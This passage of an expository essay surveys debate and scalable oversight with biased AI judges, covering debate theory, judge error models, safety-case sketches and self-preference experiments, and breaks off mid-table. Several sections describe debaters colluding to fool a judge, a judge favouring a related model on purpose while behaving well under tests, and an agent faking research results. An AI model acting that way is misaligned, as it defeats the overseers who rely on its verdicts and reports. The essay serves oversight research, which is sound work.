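# Biased judges in AI debate and scalable oversight

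## How debate and AI judges are meant to supervise stronger models

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor correctly judge or train a more capable AI system. These methods are needed because of how developers train language models. A model first learns to predict text. Developers then let it attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores are based on the choices of people who read two answers and pick the better one, so training reinforces good behaviour only as far as those people can recognise it. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), illustrates this limit with a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell just by reading it whether it will run.

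*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how hard they are to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. Other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, are ones a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well. In the hardest cases, an answer's flaws are too subtle for the person to find. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this problem with medical advice. A large language model (LLM) has absorbed far more medical research than any one clinician, but also a lot of outdated or debunked research and uninformed social media posts. The challenge is for people with no medical training to get only sound advice from it without asking a clinician. A method that achieved this might still work when models surpass clinicians too.

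### One debate, from question to reward

Debate is a protocol in which two AI debaters argue for opposing answers, or one attacks the other's answer, before a judge who picks the winner. Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Before the arguing begins, Alice commits to Alaska and Bob to Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who had to decide now would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the passport will not arrive in time, which makes Alaska seem the better choice until Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues up to a fixed limit, or until one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge then reads the whole transcript and decides who won. The reward is zero-sum, so the loser loses whatever the winner gains. Training repeats the game many times, typically with one model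 playing both sides, and the model shifts towards whatever wins.

In the original design, both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. Experimenters have often assigned them opposite sides instead, which forces one debater to defend something false.

Debate depends on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Irving and colleagues put it. The judge only has to see that the passport problem matters once Alice has raised it, which is much easier than knowing the best destination. An analogy with complexity theory suggests that this could let a limited judge settle questions far too hard for the judge to answer alone. But the judge still has to recognize the better argument. If Bob wins because he wrote more, he is rewarded for length and Alice is penalized despite being right.

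*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) uses the version of debate in which one side attacks. Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob writes a critique of her solution, and an AI judge decides whether her final answer is correct. The judge votes eight times. Alice's reward is *r*, the share of votes that go to her, and Bob's is 1 − *r*, so six votes for Alice give her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. In a Google DeepMind post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that only Alice's first answer matters once training ends. Bob tests her solution to make her score accurate, and the protocol allows him to argue against it even when it is correct.

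In AI research, "debate" can also mean that a group of models discusses a question in rounds and then takes a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this from debate as an oversight protocol, in which a judge decides the outcome.

### Consultancy and AI feedback

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to accept it. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), the consultant is instructed to argue for the correct answer in 50% of cases. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) run every question twice, with the consultant arguing once for the correct answer and once for an incorrect one, and let the judge question the consultant before deciding. The design imitates a worst case of RLHF, in which the person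 giving feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. In a milder form, open consultancy, the consultant argues for whichever answer the model itself would have given. In both forms, the judge has to find any flaws in the consultant's argument without help.

RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training a model on rewards given by an AI judge. The term comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022). In that paper, a model produced two responses to a prompt designed to draw out harmful behaviour, and a model then chose the response that better fitted a written principle. Many such choices were used to train a preference model, a separate network whose score for a response became the reward. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) adds a more direct variant without a preference model, in which the judge rates each response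 from 1 to 10 during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a human prefers response *y*₁ to *y*₂ for a prompt *x* with the probability that an AI does. Any difference between the two probabilities enters the training signal.

| Scheme | What the judge reads | What the judge decides | What the verdict does in training |
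|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | An answer, or two rival ones, with arguments from both sides | Which debater wins | Moves reward from one debater to the other |
| Consultancy | One answer and the case for it | Whether to accept the answer | Rewards the consultant for being accepted |
| RLAIF | One response or a pair, with no outside argument | A score or a preference | Becomes the reward, or trains the model that assigns it |

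None of these schemes includes a way to correct the judge's bad verdicts. Researchers can check verdicts against ground truth, a correct answer known independently of the judge, which is why so many experiments use mathematics or reading comprehension. But a developer who had such answers would train on them directly instead of using a judge, as Kenton and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper, so the tasks that need a judge are those where its verdicts are hardest to check.

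### Why the judge is increasingly another model

Irving and colleagues intended humans to judge the debates but expected to have too few of them. They proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and having it judge most debates, because they assumed that judging a debate takes less ability than taking part in one.

Cost also favors AI feedback over human feedback. Nathan Lambert's textbook, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), puts the cost of one human preference label at about $1 or more as of 2026, sometimes above $10, and that of an AI label at less than a cent. Volume and speed matter at least as much. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that a single attempt at a long task can reach millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which is far too much for people to judge quickly. They also note that most work has qualities that no program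 can test. A test suite can check whether code passes, but it is a poor way to check whether anyone could maintain the code. They envision people designing the rules of the debate, auditing the results and revising the protocol instead of grading outputs.

Kenton and colleagues call it natural to use a previous-generation model as the judge when training the next one. In their experiment, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged a policy (the model under training) of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash class. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies "nested" oversight, in which trusted models oversee stronger untrusted ones, which then become the trusted models for the next step up. In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, the judge and the policy at the start of training were the same checkpoint (saved set of weights).

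In 2022, Bai and colleagues set two conditions for AI supervision. The supervisor must keep pace with the capability of the model it supervises, and it must stay aligned with what its developers intend. A developer's latest trusted model is the obvious candidate to meet both conditions. But it is unavoidably closely related to the model in training, often with the same developer, much of the same data and a similar writing style.

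### Impartiality as a test

An impartial judge decides on the merits of the arguments, regardless of who made them, their order or their style. Experimenters can test for this by swapping the order of the two answers, removing or exchanging the debaters' names, or rewriting an argument in plainer or fancier prose without changing its content. The same answer should win after each of these changes.

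AI judges do not always return the same verdict on the same input, so a single changed verdict is weak evidence of bias, and experimenters have to compare rates. Suppose a judge picks answer A 80% of the time when A comes first and 60% of the time when A comes second. The 20-point gap is the effect of position. Lee and colleagues correct for it by querying the judge in both orders and averaging the results, which in this example gives A 70%. The effect of authorship is harder to remove, because a judge may still recognise the author from the prose after the name is taken off. A serious check therefore also needs the text to be rewritten, preferably by a model related to neither side.

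These tests can show that a judge is partial, but not that it is accurate. A judge that chooses at random passes all of them over enough trials. So does a judge with a fixed false belief about the subject, because it picks the same wrong answer whatever the answer's position, name or wording. Detecting that kind of error requires checking the judge's decisions against answers known to be correct. Irving and colleagues worried about the same error in people, who are prone to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion.

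### Four ways to get a verdict wrong

Random error is the most innocent failure. The judge slips, the slip has no pattern, and a second hearing may well come out differently.

Other judging errors depend on features of the text. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) highlights anchoring (clinging to an early figure or claim), being swayed by jargon, missing fallacies, and preferring longer text. Belief bias and a preference for whichever answer comes first also belong in this group. Any debater can exploit these biases, whatever its relation to the judge.

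A judge can also favour an answer because of its source. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others, and family preference is the same tendency towards models that share a developer, lineage or training data with the judge. The harm depends on the scheme. When both debaters are copies of one model, a general preference for that model helps both sides equally, so it mostly cancels out. The bias matters when the competitors come from different families, or when one of two answers happens to sound more like the judge.

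A judge can show self-preference without intending to. It can also deliberately pass a bad answer to serve some end, such as getting a related model through a check. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper on automated decisions, lists self-preference and collusion between instances of one model as separate risks. The distinction is worth keeping because the swap and rewrite tests should reveal an unintended bias, but a judge that favours a related model on purpose could behave perfectly whenever it detects a test. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that debaters pose a similar problem, since two misaligned debaters could collude to fool the judge. Their approach relies on starting from models that are not yet that misaligned.

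### A hundred verdicts

Suppose two judges each decide the same 100 debates. The first errs at random, with a 30% chance of a wrong verdict each time it hears a debate. The second is always wrong on the same 30 questions and always right on the other 70. Both average 70 correct verdicts, so an experimenter who had them judge each debate once and looked only at accuracy could not tell them apart.

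Each judge could instead hear every debate several times and give its majority verdict. With three votes, the random judge's majority is wrong when at least two votes are wrong, which happens with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216. More votes reduce this probability further.

| Votes per debate | Expected wrong majorities, random judge | Wrong majorities, fixed judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
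| 3 | about 22 | 30 |
| 5 | about 16 | 30 |
| 11 | about 8 | 30 |
| 21 | about 3 | 30 |

The fixed judge has a bias, meaning that its errors lean in a predictable direction. The eight votes per debate in the Google DeepMind experiment average out much of the random error but do not reduce this systematic error. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, treats the two kinds of error as separate requirements. A protocol needs enough samples to overcome noise in the judge, and it also has to work when the judge is systematically wrong.

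An AI judge's consistency is not much of a reason to trust it because, by Lambert's rule of thumb, AI preference data has low noise and high bias, while human preference data has high noise and low bias. The fixed judge looks better than the random judge because it agrees with itself every time, while two passes by the random judge agree on only 58% of the debates (0.7² + 0.3²).

Training widens the difference between random and systematic judging errors. Random errors push the model in no particular direction, but systematic errors repeatedly reward the same behavior, which the model can learn to produce (reward hacking). Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a majority vote among several judges might beat a single judge, but if a second judge is wrong on the same questions as the first, its vote won't correct those errors. Error correlation is the degree to which two judges, or a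 judge and the model it judges, are wrong on the same questions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared weights, data and training processes may make the outputs of AI systems more correlated than comparable human work.

How well do debate and RLAIF work when the judge is biased, especially when it is related to the model it judges? When answers are equally good, do AI judges favour their own, those of related models or those of AI systems in general, and by how much? Does an opposing debater expose a judge's systematic errors or learn to exploit them? Can developers keep a judge's bias within known limits on tasks where nobody has the right answers to check against?

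## What the theory of debate assumes about the judge

The case for debate began with a theorem from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts questions by the time and memory a computer needs to answer them. Irving and colleagues modeled the human judge as an algorithm that runs in limited time and never makes a mistake, then worked out how hard a question it could settle when two debaters of unlimited ability argue in front of it. The result depends heavily on the judge never making a mistake, but later theorists have done much more to relax the assumptions about the debaters than those about the judge.

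### From quick checks to PSPACE

In this theory, a method is quick if its number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the question, such as *n*² steps for a question of *n* symbols, rather than 2ⁿ. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a quick method can answer. PSPACE is the class of those that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Because a computer can reuse its memory, PSPACE includes questions for which every known method needs an exponential number of steps, such as who wins a board game of limited length if both sides play perfectly.

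A quick judge working alone can decide only questions in P. If an adviser supplies a proof along with the answer, the judge can decide questions in NP, those whose "yes" answers have quickly checkable proofs. With two competing debaters, Alice and Bob, the judge can decide harder questions. The judge can be written as a function *H* that returns 1 when Alice has won. To be sure of winning on question *q*, Alice needs an opening statement *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 for every reply *y* Bob could make, or in symbols ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the chain. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide everything in PSPACE. The proof takes two lines, because a textbook theorem turns any PSPACE question into such a chain, and each statement in the debate supplies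 the value of one variable in the chain.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. In a small version, Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to give a count for each half of the range, and since the two counts must add up to seven, at least one of them is false. She says there are four primes below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, when there are two. Bob picks the upper half, and she has to split it again, into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob picks 12 to 15. She says there is one prime in the pair 12 and 13, and one in the pair 14 and 15. Bob picks the last pair, so she has to say which number is prime, and she says 15. The judge notices that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

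The judge has checked only one of the sixteen numbers and done some addition. For about a billion numbers, thirty splits would be enough. The full tree of possible challenges is far too large for the judge to inspect, but Bob knows which branch contains the lie, so the judge only needs to follow one path from top to bottom.

"AI safety via debate" presents this as an analogy and says that machine learning is not expected to reach the whole of PSPACE. The theorem also lets the designer choose a judge to suit each problem, but nobody can choose the beliefs of a person or a language model in that way.

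### What one wrong verdict does

If the judge thinks that 15 is prime, Alice wins with her false total of seven, and Bob can do nothing about it because every other number in her account is true. The same judge would rule against an honest Alice who claimed six, since Bob could steer the debate to 15 and win there. So one wrong verdict among sixteen reverses the answer, and in the larger version one among a billion does.

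In other trees, the judge's errors matter less. Suppose Alice's claim is false, and she has two possible arguments for it, each with two possible replies from Bob. If the judge's verdicts are correct, Bob can always win by picking the right reply.

| Alice's argument | Bob's reply | Correct verdict | Result of the debate if the judge errs only here |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | Alice | Bob still wins |
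| First | Second | Bob | Alice wins |
| Second | First | Bob | Alice wins |
| Second | Second | Alice | Bob still wins |

Two of the four possible mistakes do no harm, because they give Bob a verdict he did not need. A judge biased towards Alice never makes these. Such a judge makes mistakes only in the two middle rows, where a single mistake is enough for Alice to win. This is one reason a bias can do more damage than the same number of random errors.

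Good debaters also look for the judge's mistakes. Irving and colleagues ran a small test in which the judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. The judge's mistakes were scattered over the digits with random pixels, but after debate they clustered on 8 and 9, because a liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so nobody could point to a blank spot where an 8 would have a line.

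### A falsehood the judge already believes

In the hardest case, which Irving and colleagues raise themselves, Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes, and Bob may have no reply that would change the judge's mind. A debate explores only one line of argument, and Bob's argument may rely on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Belief bias makes this worse, because the judge may score Bob lower before he has finished.

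They answer that the PSPACE argument implies a threshold of judging ability, above which only the debaters' capacity limits what debate can settle. Whether people are above that threshold is a question for experiments. The threshold can be very high. In the prime-counting game, a judge who is right about all but one of a billion numbers is still below it.

Irving and colleagues also list remedies besides a majority vote among several judges. Psychologists can partly predict who resists belief bias from tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness, so developers could give those people's verdicts more weight. The wording of instructions also matters, since people score higher on science tests when asked what is known instead of what they believe. Training the judges might help, or it might be enough to know which questions not to give them. The debaters will also try to influence the judge's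 beliefs, but Irving and colleagues concede that this helps only if belief bias is easier to reduce than to amplify. A judge who is confident in a false belief gives debaters a reason to lie. Irving and colleagues would accept a debate that ends in an honest admission of ignorance, but think that successful lies "could be disastrous".

### A judge with the wrong prior

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model this kind of judge mathematically. In their model, the world is a long list of features that both debaters can see and the judge cannot. The answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on those features. Each debater states an answer, and then they take turns revealing features, *N* each. The debaters may not lie about a feature, on the grounds that the judge could check it. The judge starts with a prior, which gives the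 probability of every way the world might be before any evidence comes in, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each revelation.

If the judge ends up believing *b* and the debaters answered *a*₁ and *a*₂, the first debater receives |*b* − *a*₂| − |*b* − *a*₁|, and the second receives the negative of that. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief therefore scores higher, and the true answer does not appear in the formula.

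An unbiased judge has a prior that matches how often each kind of world occurs. To model a biased judge, Kovařík and Carey change this prior and keep the rest of the model the same. Suppose a claim is true only if five conditions hold, and all five do. Each debater may reveal four features. The honest debater reveals four of the conditions, and her opponent reveals unrelated features, so the judge must rely on the prior for the fifth condition. A judge whose prior gives it a 50% chance ends up 50% confident in the claim, and one whose prior gives it a 10% chance ends up 10% confident, even though the claim is true and all the relevant evidence the judge has heard supports it.

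One more turn would have fixed this. When a debater has time to reveal every feature that matters, the judge's prior doesn't affect the answer, unless it gave the actual world zero probability. So in this model a wrong prior is most dangerous in debates that are too short for their subject. Kovařík and Carey show that even with an unbiased judge, a debate just one feature too short can, in the worst case, go as wrong as possible. They suggest that such failures might become the norm with a biased judge.

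They also propose that if the outcome depends heavily on who speaks last, the debate is probably far from the truth. But a wrong prior need not produce this warning sign. When the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, each one multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed amount. Suppose the right starting odds for a claim are even, but the judge starts at 1 to 9. The side for the claim has two arguments that each triple the odds, and the other side has two that each halve them. Together they multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × ½ × ½ = 2.25. An unbiased judge finishes at 2.25 to 1, or 69%, and the biased judge finishes at 0.25 to 1, or 20%. Neither figure depends on who speaks last, so the warning sign doesn't reveal the bias.

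Kovařík and Carey suggest the biased prior as a direction for future work, but they don't prove any limit on how wrong a debate can go as the prior gets worse. They also assume that the judge updates flawlessly from its biased prior, which belief bias would prevent in people.

### Human judgement as an oracle

The 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real model has. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest side can win with a realistic amount of work. The protocols are meant for tasks such as drafting a long contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and no expert has time to read every draft. They treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns a verdict in one step. In the simplest protocol, one debater writes out every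 step of its work and the other names one step it says is wrong. The verifier checks only that step, asking a human if the step needs judgement, so the number of human verdicts stays constant however long the work is.

The theorem does not require an accurate judge, even though so much depends on so few verdicts, because the right answer is defined as the one the full procedure would give with the same judge answering at every step. If the judge is wrong about some step, the debate reproduces the mistake with fewer verdicts, and the theorem still holds.

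In one of their examples, a model, Alice, reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves one out because of a methodological flaw. Alice has to state how likely a human is to see that flaw, say 75%. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75%. If the study is actually sound but three-quarters of the raters mistakenly see a flaw, Alice's 75% still wins, and a debater who said 5% because there is no flaw would lose.

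The theory allows for judges whose verdicts vary, but it requires the procedure to be "*K*-Lipschitz": if the judge's probability of saying yes shifts by at most δ on every question, the probability of a final yes shifts by less than *K*δ. With *K* = 5, a judge who is one percentage point off on every question moves the result by less than five points. But δ is the largest shift on any question, so a judge who is always wrong about one question and right about all the others has a δ of 1. The bound is then 5, which places no limit on the shift because a probability can't change by more than 1.

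In their conclusion, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call human judgement "fallible in many ways" and expect real oracles to have flaws. They leave open whether debate could still work if the oracle were wrong on some subset of questions, either an arbitrary subset of limited size or a random one.

### The final round of prover-estimator debate

The 2023 protocols require Alice to write out her whole argument in advance. If she is allowed to expand only the part under dispute, the debate is much shorter, but she can cheat by splitting an easy question into parts that nobody can check. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. For example, suppose a number is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows both debaters that it has factors, but neither can find them. Alice claims that it has none, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that each range contains none. Bob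 knows that at least one of her claims about the ranges is false, but he cannot tell which.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob assigns a probability to each subclaim instead of picking one to attack. Alice must then pick a probability she says is wrong and state whether it is too high or too low. If she does not know where her own flaw is, she cannot do this reliably, and she gains very little. The debate moves down one level at a time until, in the last round, a human verdict settles whether Bob's probability was wrong.

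The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round as the debate moves from claims to subclaims. ρ measures how sensitive an argument is to errors in its parts: if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. The paper's example, for which ρ is 4, is a body of research in which two-thirds of the studies find that a drug works, so the majority survives some bad studies. With three levels of splitting, the reward in the last round can then be 256 times the reward for the opening claim.

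The human therefore gives a verdict where the most reward is at stake, and the proof depends on this. An honest Alice may face a Bob who lies in every round, and she can lose a little each time. She still comes out ahead because, as the paper puts it, Bob or eventually the human oracle "must tell the truth", and she then wins more than she has lost. If the oracle is also wrong, she loses the largest stake too.

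Within those limits, the protocol guarantees that an honest Bob needs not much more computing power than a dishonest Alice to hold his own against her, even when her argument is obfuscated. The protocol rejects arguments that are too sensitive to small errors, so the paper describes this as a limit on usefulness, not safety. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability, the paper's term for the limit on this sensitivity. The paper also points out that developers could tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has succeeded. With a judge who errs consistently, though, that payoff could look healthy even if training had failed, because the same judge decides it.

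*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses a single prover instead of two debaters, but its computations still call on an oracle. Its short survey of recent debate theory gives obfuscated arguments as its example of a limitation, which is a weakness of debaters. Theorists do seem to have put their effort into problems of that kind.

### The judge in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. In the sketch, debate training keeps the agent's error rate below a limit, further training while the agent is in use keeps it there, and the company arranges the agent's work so that a few errors cannot cause a catastrophe.

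Since nobody can check all of the agent's answers directly, the safety case compares the debate with an imaginary procedure called *M*, which follows every possible argument to its end and asks a simulated human judge about each one. The safety case requires *M* to be right most of the time, so the developer has to address judge error explicitly. The human judges must have bounded systematic error with respect to reality, and the model that simulates them must have bounded systematic error with respect to the humans. These bounds add up, so if the humans are wrong on 3% of questions and the simulation departs from them on 2%, the simulated judge may be wrong on as many as 5%.

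For the human part, Buhl and colleagues would run trial debates in fields such as mathematics and compare the verdicts with known answers. They acknowledge that accuracy in mathematics may not carry over to fields without known answers, that tests for known biases will miss unknown ones, and that it is hard to say how low an error rate is low enough. Their main worry about the simulated judge is that it will misrepresent human judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the model in training. They would use tests to show that the judge is not capable of such deception, but they admit that a sufficiently capable judge might fail those tests.

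The company's last check on the agent's work also depends on the judge. A checker model debates each finished research paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. Suppose a false paper has a one-in-ten chance of passing each check. If the checks are independent, its chance of passing five is one in 100,000. But if it passes because the judge holds a false belief that the paper relies on, the other four checks add nothing.

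Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case, and they do not think current techniques allow a strong argument of this kind. They hope for improvements, including a protocol that lets debaters block questions on which humans are likely to be biased. Irving, a co-author, has sketched one.

### Letting the challenger overrule the judge

In a 2025 post for UK AISI, Irving starts by assuming that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. The fraction is measured over a distribution μ, which specifies how often each question comes up. This assumption is weaker than assuming a perfect judge.

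1. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob argues that it is false.
2. Bob chooses a rule that picks out the questions on which he rejects the judge's verdict. The rule may cover at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ.
3. Whenever the debate calls for a verdict on one of those questions, Bob writes the verdict himself, and it can be anything he likes.
4. Alice wins only if her claim survives Bob's changes.

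Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε = 1%. The judge is wrong on at most ten of them, and Bob may overwrite the judge's answers to ten. If Alice's claim is false, Bob can correct every answer the judge gets wrong. The debate then runs as if the judge were perfect, and Alice loses. This works even if Bob isn't honest, as long as he wants to win and knows which questions the judge gets wrong.

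This protection also makes true claims harder to prove, because Bob can use the same ten rewrites against them. Alice therefore cannot win with a proof in which every step has to hold. She could win with eleven separate arguments that have no question in common, because the rewrites would leave at least one of them intact. Irving concludes that, with debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win if and only if there is an argument that withstands an ε-fraction of errors.

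Bob's rule has to cover every possible question, so it is far too large to write down. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once the question is known. The verifier asks Cliff about each verdict as it comes up and resets him every time, so that he cannot adjust one answer to fit another. It also tests him on a sample of questions from μ to check that he does not reject too many. With ε = 1% and a sample of 1,000, he should reject about ten at most. Cliff has to have thought out a great deal in advance, which Irving admits could be very hard. If the debaters have realistic limits, the protocol can only allow for errors in sets of questions that are easy to describe. Irving suspects, without much confidence, that it would still be worth something.

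### Which questions count

All of this depends on μ, which could mean the questions people ordinarily receive or the questions that reach the judge once the debaters have trained to play well. Irving warns that the two can be very different.

Suppose a judge is wrong on 1,000 of 100,000 equally common ordinary questions, or 1%. During training, the debaters discover that certain kinds of question favor them. By the end, every debate comes down to one of 500 questions, all of which the judge gets wrong. Its error rate is then 100% on the questions it actually has to decide, even though it is still 1% on ordinary questions.

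Bob's power to overrule the judge gives very different results depending on which questions the protocol counts.

| Questions in μ | Verdicts Bob may overwrite at ε = 1% | Effect on the 500 debate questions |
|---|---|---|
| The 500 debate questions | 5 | 495 wrong verdicts stand |
| All 100,000 ordinary questions | 1,000 | Bob can overwrite all 500, right or wrong |

In the first row, the assumption about the judge is false, since its error rate on those questions is far above 1%. In the second row, the assumption is true and Bob can correct every error. But he could also overturn all 500 answers if the judge had been right about them, and then no true claim that rests on those answers could win.

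A limit on steering would cap the judge's error rate in debates. If no question came up in debates more than ten times as often as in ordinary use, a judge that is wrong on 1% of questions in ordinary use would be wrong on at most 10% in debates. In the example, the 500 questions come up 200 times as often as in ordinary use, and nothing in debate training discourages that. Developers can at least learn the distribution of debate questions from the trained debaters, as Irving notes, whereas they may not know the ordinary one. For either distribution, it remains an assumption that the judge is wrong on at most ε of the questions.

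### Wei Dai's objections

In the comments on Irving's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wants assumptions about the judge that experiments can verify, but many of the questions people would answer in a debate have no known answers to compare with theirs.

Irving had two replies. More resources can sometimes produce better answers, for instance from teams with more expertise and time. If developers also know μ, which is hard to determine, this gives them "some purchase on ε". But comparing quick judges with careful ones misses the errors they share. If a quick judge is wrong on 5% of questions and the careful team makes the same mistake on three-fifths of those, the comparison reveals errors on only 2% of questions.

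The other option is for developers to raise ε until it starts to get in the way of useful progress, then lower it a little. Irving concedes that this "isn't amazing". It finds the largest ε that leaves the protocol useful, which isn't necessarily related to how often the judge is wrong. If the tuning ends at 2% and the judge's real error rate is 5%, the guarantee no longer holds, and the developers would have no way of telling.

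Wei Dai also doubted that hard claims could ever win. In Wei Dai's example, the judge is an oracle that always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop, which no algorithm can work out for every program. Alice claims that a program *T* stops. If she cannot prove it, she has to ask the oracle about *T* or related programs. Those are a tiny fraction of all programs, so if μ weights all programs equally, Bob can overwrite every answer that matters, and Alice loses even though the judge was never wrong. The example assumes that Bob sees the question before he decides what to reject, and the procedure with Cliff does begin with the question.

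He was not sure how relevant the analogy was, but the same thing can happen to ordinary claims. Suppose there are 300 studies of the drug, and 200 find that it works. If μ covers only questions about these studies, ε = 1% lets Bob overturn three verdicts, too few to change the majority. If μ covers 100,000 questions on all subjects, he may overturn 1,000, more than enough to reverse all 300. A broad μ therefore lets Bob defeat well-supported claims. A narrow μ avoids this, but requires the judge to be reliable on exactly the kind of question that the debaters have steered it towards. Any practical version of the protocol would need a μ somewhere in between, and nobody has yet shown how to choose one.

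### A judge who recognises the speaker

No theorem here covers a judge whose errors depend on who is speaking. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the judge's belief depends on which features have been revealed, regardless of who revealed them. In the 2023 and 2025 protocols and in Irving's proposal, the oracle takes a question and returns a verdict. None of these papers assumes any limit on how far a verdict may shift when the same words come from a different model. Buhl and colleagues come closest when they worry about a simulated judge that colludes with the model in training, but their concern is deliberate deception, not unintended favouritism.

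Prover-estimator debate looks particularly vulnerable to a judge that prefers one model's writing. In the last round, the oracle judges pieces of a proof that Alice's model has supplied, while Bob has contributed only probabilities. A preference for that model's writing therefore does not cancel out the way it would between two copies of the model arguing in prose. Bob's best response would be to raise his probabilities to match the judge's leaning, even where the facts don't support them.

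One could try to repair the theory by counting the same claim from two different models as two questions. Irving's assumption would then apply to a judge that favours some models, but μ would have to include the right models as well as the right subjects. Suppose a judge is wrong on 1% of claims from unrelated models and 6% of claims from its own family, and a tenth of the claims in a test set come from that family. The test gives an error rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%, so the developers set ε at 1.5%. If they then use the judge to train a new model from the judge's family, all of Alice's claims come from that family, and the judge is wrong on 6% of them, four times as often as the protocol allows.

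## Experiments on whether AI judges favour their own answers

The theory of debate sets no limit on how much a judge may favour one speaker. Experimenters have mostly measured this bias in the simplest case, where an AI judge compares its own answer with someone else's.

By 2023, several groups had noticed that GPT-4 and other models scored their own text generously. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether the models did this because they recognised the text as their own. The researchers collected 2,000 news articles with human-written summaries and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 summarise them. Each model was then shown its own summary and one by another model or a person, both unlabelled, and had to pick the better one in some trials and its own in others. The researchers recorded the probability the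 model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of presentation. Order had a large effect. When the summaries swapped places, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%.

GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It also preferred them considerably more strongly than human annotators did. In 900 comparisons, the annotators chose GPT-4's summaries over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time.

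To test whether recognition causes preference, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With 500 examples, both models passed 90% accuracy, and their preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with accuracy. The summaries had not improved, so better writing did not explain the rise.

"LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations" cautions that a correlation between self-recognition and self-preference does not prove that one causes the other. A simpler explanation is that a model trained to pick its own text out of two summaries may keep picking it when the question changes to quality. Control models trained on length or vowel counts do not rule this out, because they never practised picking their own text. Recognition was also weak when models saw one summary at a time. GPT-4 put the chance that it was the author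 at 3.9% for its own summaries and 19.5% for Llama 2's.

### When the judge's answers are better

A strong model's preference for its own answers is often justified. For example, a judge might compare its answers with another model's on 100 mathematics problems, where exactly one of the two answers to each problem is right.

| | Judge picks its own answer | Judge picks the rival's answer | Total |
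|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own answer is right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Rival's answer is right | 10 | 10 | 20 |

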